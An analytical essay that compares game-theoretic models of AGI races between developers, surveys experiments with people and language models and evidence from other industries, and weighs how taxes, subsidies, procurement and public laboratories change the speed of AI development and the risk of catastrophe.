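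Players may also fail to reach the safest equilibrium. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too, because one player's restraint cannot help if the others show none. Polborn, following earlier work on similar games, expects players to settle on the safest equilibrium. Ten developers might find it harder than two to settle on that equilibrium, which would work against his result.

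### The assumption that divides them

The two models disagree even when their developers have the same preferences. Enmity of e in Armstrong and colleagues' model corresponds to π = e/(1 − e) in Polborn's, so e = 0.5 is the same as π = 1. With those preferences, five players are safer than two in Polborn's model, but five teams are more dangerous than two in Armstrong and colleagues' table.

Whether more developers make a race more dangerous depends mostly on whose carelessness determines the risk. If it is only the winner's, each team has less to lose from its own recklessness as the field grows, because a team in a large field rarely wins. This effect disappears if the risk depends on the least careful team instead.

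Polborn's result reverses if only the winner's system could cause a catastrophe. The pressure in his model would then become α(N − 1)π/[N(1 + π)], which rises with every extra player. For α = 1 and π = 0.1, the risk would be 4.3 percent with two players, 5.7 percent with three and 6.8 percent with five.

If the older model is changed in the opposite way, so that the least careful team sets the risk for all, its result weakens but does not reverse. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent in the original version. With the change, the risk would rise from 25 to 40 percent in the safest equilibrium. More teams are still worse because a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, whereas in Polborn's contest the benefit of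 a small step shrinks as players join.

Assuming that only the winner's choices affect the risk is reasonable if the first AGI is so powerful that it ends the race at once. But if several developers reach similar capabilities within months of each other, one that is behind could just as easily cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues allow for this in their two-player model by making the risk a weighted average of what the winner and the loser do. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight increases, partly because the player who is behind cuts more corners and partly because each player relies on the other's caution. Polborn's result therefore requires both that losers can cause a disaster and that the least careful player bears the full effect of its own choice, which is not averaged with anyone else's.

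### A race measured in months

Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory puts a fixed 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

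Slowing down gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means the world lives with dangerous systems for longer. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. In Gan's main scenario, V is positive, and it is larger when laboratories are moving fast.

A laboratory that finishes a month earlier gains r, because it receives its reward sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N, because its chance of winning the commercial prize improves. Here κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start counts, and π now means the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Since each laboratory causes one Nth of the total hazard, its extra speed adds only V/N. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if V/N is at least as large as its gain from speed. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that V has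 to clear:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three laboratories, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize. If a common rule set one research share for all the laboratories, the hurdle would be only r, because nobody gains a lead when everyone speeds up together and the share would be set with the whole hazard in mind. A lone laboratory would face the same hurdle.

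| | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a fourth laboratory raises the risk less than adding a third, because with four, the laboratories already put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research and cannot go any faster. A fifth laboratory would therefore not change the risk.

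#### What goes into the numbers

The row for three laboratories is an input to the model, not a finding. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which presents them as judgments. Gan assumes that three racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and he chooses κ to produce that share. He also assumes the discount rate, the prize's share, and a stock of computing that doubles every six months. The model produces the rows for two and four laboratories after he has fitted it to the row for three.

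Fitting κ this way probably exaggerates the contest. Real laboratories do research partly because better models bring in more customers during the race. Gan leaves that income out, so the fitted κ also reflects research that laboratories might do even without a rival. If a head start counted half as much, three laboratories would use 8 percent of their computing for capability research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it counted twice as much, they would go as fast as they could and the risk would be 81 percent.

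Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75. Three racing laboratories then need a hazard reduction of only 1.7 percent to accept a month of delay, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. No value of κ reproduces the assumed research share if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent or if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.

The figure of 69 months under the common rule also seems to rest on an optimistic assumption about investment. Laboratories that use 0.06 percent of their computing for capability research finish only because their total computing grows nearly 3,000-fold over that period. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth while the laboratories were deliberately progressing so slowly.

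More safety research reduces the risk less than it could, because racing laboratories respond by speeding up. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, three of them would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. A common rule on speed would lower the risk to about 4 percent with the same share spent on safety.

#### If every laboratory brings its own hazard

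The main version of Gan's model divides the total hazard at a given speed among the laboratories, so four laboratories are together no more dangerous than two working at the same speed. This isolates the effect of rivalry, but it is an odd description of the world, since a fourth project adds another place for something to go wrong. It also means that each laboratory bears less of the danger it creates as the field grows, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

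In his alternative, every laboratory has its own fixed hazard, set at the level each has in the three-laboratory case. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent a month with two laboratories, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. The pressure on each laboratory peaks at three and then falls, which resembles Polborn's column for π = 10.

In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five, because the extra source of danger outweighs the slower pace. If the pace did not change, a fourth laboratory would raise the risk from 75 to 84 percent. Gan presents the increase in total risk as a numerical result for his scenario and does not prove it in general. The result shows that more rivals can make each developer more careful while making the world less safe. This cannot happen in Polborn's model, because two equally careless players are no more dangerous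 than one.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In their model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to devote more of it to speed.

#### Publishing everything

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's systems, so each bears all of the hazard it creates. The hurdle falls to r however many laboratories there are, and they slow to the pace of the common rule.

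If only the contest were removed, for example by awarding the prize by lottery, three laboratories would use 0.33 percent of their computing for capability research, and the risk would be 12 percent. Open source does more because it also addresses the hazard that laboratories impose on one another.

Real open-weight releases are far from this ideal because developers delay them, which preserves their lead, and keep much of their research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, a factor Gan leaves out. If only one developer publishes, its release could just as easily help a follower catch up and join the race.

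### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple version of such a race online. Their analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied.

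A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The experiment did not confirm either of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

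The rules may explain the first of these results. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright and earns about 110 points, unless there is a setback. Even in the most dangerous version, the risk of a setback is 10 percent, so the expected reward is about 99 points. At every level of risk, then, choosing Unsafe once had a higher expected reward than always playing Safe, if the rival did not respond.

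The clearest pattern in the data is that players often copied each other. When the two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. The researchers found this only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not establish cause and effect.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's title, "Falling behind drives unsafe development", which goes well beyond what the experiment found. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate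 points slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose Unsafe again.

All of these people played in pairs, so the experiment cannot show how adding a third company would affect the race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran races with up to five companies, but used language models as the players. In races between two companies, the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

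Two OpenAI models also played in larger groups, in 180 races with 6,120 decisions:

| Unsafe moves | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model's play became steadily more or less careful as companies joined. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because the payoffs changed with group size. When everybody played Safe, each company earned 0.33 points a round with three companies and nothing with four, and lost 0.2 points with five. The instructions also grew longer, and the study has no two-company race under matching conditions. Pham and colleagues decline to infer an effect of group size from these figures.

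Language models also probably don't always understand the game. When tested, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model that the head of its company liked taking risks could raise its share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results may therefore reflect the instructions more than the competition.

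The human experiment is better evidence, but only about how people respond to a rival they can watch. A setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, so the game leaves out the risk of a shared catastrophe and cannot help decide between Polborn's assumption and that of Armstrong and colleagues. Fernández Domingos and Han list this omission among their study's limitations, and suggest that later experiments test monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

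### Rivalry and safety in other industries

Biologists who study the shape of proteins race to publish first. They deposit their results in a public database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, and this score is an unusually objective measure of how careful they were. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used facts known before a project began to predict how much attention each structure would attract. They then compared structures near the top of the predicted range with those near the bottom.

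The promising structures were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about being first, which suggests that any extra difficulty of working on important proteins does not fully explain it. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

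This is the best field evidence that rivalry makes people less careful, and it fits the theory of entry, in which a larger prize attracts more competitors. Unlike an AI catastrophe, however, the poor work could be repaired by repeating it. Other scientists later redid much of it and recovered most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

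Car inspections show a similar pattern. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations and found that stations with more competitors passed cars more often. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a strict station risks losing them to a lenient one. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more emissions cheating by carmakers.

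Airlines are the main counterexample. A study published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, covered 1972 to 1986, when the United States opened its airlines to competition. The researchers expected safety to suffer, but found no sign that deregulation increased passenger deaths. Savage (2012), in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, adds that airlines hardly ever advertise their safety, and that similar airlines in the same region usually have safety records too close to tell apart.

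One likely reason for the difference is who suffers from carelessness and who notices it. A plane crash is public, kills the airline's own customers and brings in investigators. The extra pollution from a car that should have failed its test harms strangers, and neither the driver nor the station compensates them. AI developers face both situations. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice can lose its maker business, so competition may well improve that kind of safety. A disaster that harms everyone is more like the pollution, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the company.

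### What AI developers have done

OpenAI expressed concern early on about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes this phrase from the company's charter. But the evidence about actual conduct is mixed.

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public in 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best available systems had narrowed. The release was easier to justify without a lead, but Anthropic had held Claude back while it was still ahead.

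Other cases suggest that having rivals does weaken a developer's safety work. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

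That clause resembles the copying in the human experiment. It also recalls Polborn's argument, because a developer has little reason to stay careful once another has set the level of danger. But the clause concerns what one rival does and would apply equally with two developers or ten. The number of leading developers has also changed too little since 2018 for their conduct to show how an additional developer affects safety.

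## What taxes, subsidies and public laboratories do to a race

A government can change an AI race even if the same developers stay in it. It can tax the winner, make computing power more expensive or cheaper, pay for safety research, or attach conditions to the AI systems it buys. It can also set up its own laboratory or merge the existing developers into one. Most of these measures affect both speed and safety, and in several models a measure meant to reduce the danger can increase it.

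### One budget for speed and safety

In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely if AGI arrives.

When more firms share a fixed pool of chips and researchers, they put more of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Because the pool is fixed, the extra danger comes entirely from how the firms use it. In Gan's model, by contrast, every additional laboratory brings its own computing power.

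Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, and they race anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm $50 billion, and otherwise earns the winner $300 billion. With five equal firms, each expects $36 billion from the prize and a $20 billion loss from disaster, so AGI is worth $16 billion to it. With ten firms, each expects only $18 billion from the prize, so AGI is worth minus $2 billion. All ten would be better off if nobody built it. But if one firm drops out and the other nine continue, it still faces the disaster and expects to lose $20 billion instead of $2 billion. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, told the University of Chicago that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

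The critical number of firms in this example is nine if the danger stays at 40 percent, but in the actual model more firms also mean more danger. The critical number also depends on the size of the loss, and would be five if a disaster cost each firm $90 billion. Nobody knows whether today's half-dozen leading developers are above or below the critical number.

That uncertainty matters for policy because the effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work as well as move faster. They plausibly do so because they expect to gain from AGI and want it to go well. With many firms, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small industry and less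 dangerous in a crowded one, although it would delay AGI in both.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each improve welfare, but only in some circumstances. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the reverse of ordinary competition policy. The model also suggests that the heads of AI companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that slows every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to cut safety.

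### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a similar conclusion about racing at a loss in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a sunk cost I. The system is safe with probability π, and the follower then gets a share S of its value. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

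leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π).

With I = 10, π = 0.5 and S = 0, a player deploys once AGI is worth more than 20, whether the loss from a disaster would be 100 or 1,000. For D = 100, the table compares this threshold with the value at which deployment covers the leader's own expected losses and the value at which it benefits the two players together.

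| | Leading beats following | Leader breaks even | The two players together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 10, S = 0 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| I = 10, S = 0.25 | 40 | 160 | 220 |
| I = 20, S = 0 | 40 | 140 | 240 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region" because players there deploy at an expected loss. In the top row, increasing D to 1,000 leaves the first threshold at 20 but raises the second from 120 to 1,020. A greater danger therefore widens the range without deterring anyone.

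Either doubling the sunk cost or giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles the first threshold. Sharing a quarter still leaves a wide gap, because the leader keeps less and needs a higher value to break even. In this example, the gap closes only when the follower gets about 45 percent of the prize, which makes all three thresholds 220.

The result depends heavily on the follower's payoff, which assumes that if one player waits, its rival deploys. If both players could wait, each would get zero. At V = 100, a player that deploys expects to lose 10, so it would wait if it trusted its rival to do the same. The danger is irrelevant to a player's choice only if that player expects its rival to deploy regardless.

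The treatment of cost is also doubtful. In the model, only the leader pays I, and only when it deploys. Real developers, including the loser, spend most of the money long before then. If both have already paid, I cancels just as D does, and in a winner-take-all race each would deploy at any positive value. A charge would make developers more patient only if it fell due at deployment.

### Taxes

A tax on the winner reduces both the number of developers and their spending. In the raffle with an entry fee, a prize of $900 billion and an entry cost of $36 billion support five developers, which together spend $720 billion on research. If the government takes 36 percent of the prize, only four enter, and they spend $432 billion.

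A tax on chips that doubled the price of research would halve the amount of research, but all five developers would still enter if the entry cost stayed the same. If the entry cost consists of computing power and also doubles, only three would enter.

These calculations assume that every developer pays the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms could move their data centres, model training, patents or reported profits to places with lower taxes. A tax in one country could then drive out its developers and leave the race to others. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a tax of just over an eighth on the leader alone is enough to put its rival ahead.

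A smaller tax that slows only the leader could still make the race more dangerous without changing who wins, because it narrows the leader's advantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader accepts more risk when the second team is close behind.

Large AI firms may be able to shape such a tax in their favour, because they have money and expertise, while the people who would benefit from the revenue are scattered and less organised. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that this could weaken the tax, protect incumbents and shift the cost to smaller companies. It is also difficult to define an AI system, since a broad definition would tax harmless software and a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

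Tan proposes that a developer place a large sum with an independent custodian and lose it if it deploys AGI without a safety certificate. In the example with a cost of 10 and no share for the follower, his formula implies that a deposit of 100 raises the first threshold from 20 to 120, and a deposit of 200 raises it to 220, the best level for the two players together. In general, the deposit has to be twice the loss that a disaster would cause each player, because the leader otherwise ignores its rival's loss.

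In the formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe, whereas under Tan's proposal anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it, whether or not harm follows. If the developer were certain to lose the money, a deposit of 100 would have the same effect in this example as one of 200. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and considers the idea most useful for disasters that people would survive. The proposal also needs a certificate that really indicates whether a system is safe.

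Ordinary fines and audits are more modest versions of the same approach. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a company that sells access to its AI model to other businesses, which bear some of the costs if the model is unsafe. Those businesses will pay more for a safer model, so the seller already has a commercial reason to invest in safety. Fines and audits increase that investment without public money, but they reduce the profits from using AI and may slow its adoption. The paper's analysis covers harm to paying customers, so it offers little guidance on disasters that mostly hurt other people.

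### Cheaper or dearer computing

Whether cheap computing makes a race safer depends on how much harder systems become to keep safe as they grow more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes players that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody wins and every player is harmed.

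Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power spent on each, X_p and X_s:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds that the player does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of safety. A and B measure the player's skill at safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing. The exponent θ measures the conflict between safety and performance. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety for a given safety effort.

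If each player buys four times as much computing power and divides it in the same proportions as before, its odds of safety are multiplied by 4^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by 41 percent at θ = 0.5 and fall by 29 percent at θ = 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold, θ = α/β, when identical players adjust their choices to the price and to each other. More expensive computing power makes the race safer if θ is above that threshold and more dangerous if it is below.

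The effect of price can be small. Suppose two identical players would each lose as much in a disaster as they would gain by winning, and the probability of a disaster is 19 percent. According to the model's equations, doubling the price of computing raises that probability to about 21 percent if θ = 0.5 and lowers it to about 18.6 percent if θ = 1.5. Nobody has measured θ for systems near AGI, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

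The model has a fixed set of players, so it leaves out the effect of a subsidy on entry, which could be large. In the raffle with an entry fee, a grant of $27 billion towards an entry cost of $36 billion would double the number of developers from five to ten. A general subsidy could therefore make each existing developer safer but still raise the total danger if each newcomer adds its own risk.

A computing subsidy would also benefit existing developers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that it always raises the profits of the company that provides a general-purpose model. The businesses that adapt this model to their own needs can be worse off, because they may pay more to prepare data and run the model while saving little on adapting it. When computing is already cheap enough, the subsidy benefits the provider, those businesses and consumers. Higher profits for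 providers give developers another reason to race.

#### Subsidising one developer

A government could also subsidise a single developer. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy can reduce the risk of disaster to any level the government chooses. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, so it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk, because the rivals are still close enough to put pressure on the favoured developer. The result for large subsidies assumes that the developer cares only about winning. One that wants AGI as early as possible for its own sake may keep hurrying after its rivals have fallen behind.

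If the government can afford only a moderate subsidy, such as half the price of computing, the best recipient depends on θ, which measures how much safety and performance conflict. When they conflict little, helping the weaker developer can be better, because falling far behind pushes it to cut corners on safety. When they conflict more, it is better to help the stronger developer, which can compete a little less hard as its lead grows. If the conflict is severe, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody.

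Helping the more careful developer does not always reduce the danger. If that developer is careful because it believes safety is hard to achieve, helping it reduces the danger when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. This result no longer holds if every developer can cause one. If the developer is careful because it fears a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise its less fearful rival, though a government would find that hard to defend. The more fearful developer keeps up much of its safety work even when it is behind, while the other takes fewer risks once it is comfortably ahead.

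Jensen and colleagues obtained these results by solving the equations on a computer for many combinations of values. They didn't prove the results, which may not hold for other values.

### Paying for safety

A subsidy for safety research seems less risky than one for computing, but it can still end up funding speed. A developer that already spends $10 billion on safety could accept a $4 billion grant, cut its own contribution to $6 billion and spend the $4 billion it saved on speed. The grant would then have the same effect as unrestricted cash. To prevent this, the government has to tie the money to a total level of safety effort, or pay for work that the developer would not otherwise have done. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on contracts that offer cheaper computing in return for a commitment to safety.

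A government could instead fund safety research at universities or public institutes and give the results to every developer. Gan models a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research. If the three laboratories kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they again speed up, using 61 percent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. For larger improvements, speeding up likewise cancels between about a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. The subsidy still lowers the risk in this model, and it doesn't drive any laboratory out of the race.

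Better safety research also brings deployment forward in Tan's model. If the chance that the system is safe rises from 50 to 80 percent, the first threshold drops from 20 to 12.5. The value at which the leader breaks even drops much further, from 120 to 37.5, so developers deploy sooner but are less likely to deploy at an expected loss. Neither model supports the claim that safety subsidies would be entirely self-defeating.

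### The government as a customer

The effect of public procurement, which Naudé and Dimitri favour, depends on who gets paid. A contract that only the first developer to reach AGI can win adds to the prize, which attracts entrants and makes everyone spend more. If the government also buys from the runner-up, the effect is like giving the follower a larger share in Tan's model. Guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the total value would raise the first threshold from 20 to 40.

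In July 2025, the American defence department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying from four developers avoids a winner-takes-all contest for the government's business. But $200 million is about a day and a half of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, too little to keep a developer in the race or make it accept burdensome conditions. A government that wanted that much influence would have to spend far more, or offer something developers cannot buy, such as access to classified data.

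Strict conditions would also exclude developers that could not or would not meet them, and would slow only those that agreed to be careful. A customer that wants an advantage over another country may ask for speed and fewer restrictions instead of safety.

### A cautious public laboratory

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public laboratory designed to put safety before speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. It could do so even though it adds a developer, which is dangerous in many of the models. Similarly, they find that when a private firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors slow down as well.

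Gan finds a weaker response from rivals. If one of three laboratories cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50 to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three as a group, the other two cut their shares only to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent. It would fall to 6 percent if all three slowed down.

Most of that improvement comes from the cautious laboratory itself. Even if its rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent, because one of the three sources of danger had nearly disappeared. A new public laboratory would leave all the existing sources in place, so it could reduce the risk only by making its rivals slow down. In Gan's calculation, the rivals' slowing accounts for about 4 of the 18 percentage points of improvement.

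Rivals may even speed up when one laboratory slows down, and this is more likely when many laboratories compete. For small changes in one laboratory's pace, Gan shows that the others follow only if the commercial prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory has at stake apart from the prize, where N is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, they always follow. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that stake, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times.

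The benefit of a public laboratory also depends on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, the laboratory's caution helps directly only when it wins. Its caution doesn't reduce the risk at all if the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, as in Polborn's model. In either case, a small public project with no chance of reaching the frontier is unlikely to improve safety by competing, although it might train researchers or test other developers' systems.

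A government might not keep its laboratory cautious. In an extension of his model, Tan lets a player believe that its system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player with a cost of 10 thinks its system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and the rival's only 40 percent, and that it would lose 100 in a disaster. Going first then seems to reduce its expected loss by 10, which cancels the cost. The player would deploy AGI at any positive value, whereas without that belief it would wait until AGI was worth 20. A public laboratory founded on the idea that it is more trustworthy than others would be especially prone to this reasoning.

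### One national project

The most drastic option is to merge a country's developers into one. Under most of the models, this would be better than letting them compete if there were no foreign developers. In Gan's example, a lone laboratory would choose a pace with a 6 percent risk. But a national merger leaves foreign developers in the race. If three laboratories became two, one in each of two countries, the risk would fall only from 75 to 53 percent.

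A merged project would also have more resources than any of its parts. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources favour safety when there are few competitors, which strengthens the case for a merger. But a state may value AGI for military reasons and accept more danger to get it. Gan's 53 percent figure assumes two ordinary commercial competitors, and two governments that feared defeat might well go faster than they would.

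In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, roughly $35 billion in today's money, which is less than OpenAI has committed to computing power for 2026 alone. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

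Others support public ownership for different reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the AI companies because he considers them a danger to jobs and freedom. Seizure would change who gets the prize, but it would not slow the race unless the state wanted to slow down. The threat of seizure could also discourage private investment well in advance, since investors would expect to lose what they had funded.

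The main danger of a national project is how other states react. A state that would have held back if others did may decide that holding back is now too risky. It might subsidise its own developers, merge them, or steal the project's research. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a rival would probably notice a secret American project and might sabotage it. Imitation would also undo the benefit of a large subsidy to one developer. If two states each paid half of their chosen developer's computing costs, neither developer would gain a lead over the other, and they would race with cheaper computing.

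### What governments have spent

The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy-led effort to use AI in science, is the nearest thing to an American national programme. The executive order that created it in November 2025 called the AI race "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but set no budget, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. The White House announced funding in July 2026, and its *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies. Skinner, writing for the science-policy group SSTI, reports that the defence department expected to commit over $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in the next.

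| Programme or spender | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, all American agencies | over $5 billion | Announced July 2026 |
| China's National AI Industry Investment Fund | about $8 billion | Established January 2025 |
| European fund for AI "gigafactories" | €20 billion | Announced February 2025 |
| OpenAI, computing power | about $50 billion | 2026 |
| Largest data-centre companies, capital investment | about $770 billion | 2026 |

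The figures are not strictly comparable, because the public ones may cover several years and the European fund includes private money. Even so, the whole Genesis commitment is about a tenth of OpenAI's one-year computing budget and less than 1 percent of what the largest data-centre companies are investing.

The Genesis money also goes mainly to science rather than to a race for AGI. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says that the mission's head, Darío Gil, is trying to double scientific productivity within a decade and disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The first 278 awards came from a $293 million funding call, or about $1 million each. *Energy debuts new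 Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts a second round of larger awards at $159 million.

Developers also support the programme. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that eleven companies promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Larger teams had to include a private partner to apply for the $293 million, and companies were more common among the winners than universities or national laboratories. Genesis therefore looks more like a mix of procurement and research grant than a public competitor. It may bring the leading developers new customers, but it does not threaten to reach AGI before they do.

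The Department of Energy now describes its awards as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science, and the original order promised American dominance in AI. A rival state that judged the programme by this language could respond as though it were a real Manhattan Project, even though the programme's budget is far smaller.

China relies more on public money, relative to private investment, than the United States does. Private AI investment in the United States is 23 times China's, according to a Stanford University report cited in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). China's national AI fund, with about 60 billion yuan, invests in companies instead of building a single state system. Public institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory also release open-weight models. This approach spreads support across many developers, which, in a race where each newcomer adds danger,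 creates a different risk than a single large project would.

The European Union's gigafactories are the closest thing to a computing subsidy. The original plan was for four or five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which companies and researchers could share. At the end of 2025, a developer needed the equivalent of about 580,000 Nvidia H100 chips to have a third of OpenAI's computing power. Even a developer with a whole gigafactory to itself would probably have less than that, unless the chips were several times as powerful as the H100. A shared gigafactory could help firms that trail the leading developers or adapt existing models, but it would hardly give Europe a developer that could compete with the leaders.

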